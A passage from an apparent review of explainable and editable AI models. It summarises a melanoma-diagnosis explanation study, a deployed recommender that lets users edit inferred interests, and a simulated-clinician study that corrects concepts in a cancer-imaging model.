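Larger medical studies have tested explanations that users couldn't edit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas. Explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, by 2.8 points over AI support without explanations. Like the phishing and sparrow results, this suggests that people can benefit from seeing relevant features even if they can't change them.

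The nearest example of a deployed system is again a recommender. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a live service that infers a user's interests, shows them in plain language and gives the user's edits priority over its own inferences. Randomised tests examined how parts of the system help deliver the content users ask for. They did not measure whether edits make a prediction more accurate, because an interest, unlike a diagnosis, has no independently correct value.

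Medical CBM research still relies on perfect corrections. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulates a clinician who corrects a cancer-imaging model by replacing every wrong concept with its recorded value. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this improved the ranking of cases by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The simulated clinician already knows which concepts are wrong, a limitation stated in the paper. Participants in the live experiments had to find the errors themselves, and even those who edited at least once changed only about a third of the wrong email concepts and half of the wrong sparrow concepts.
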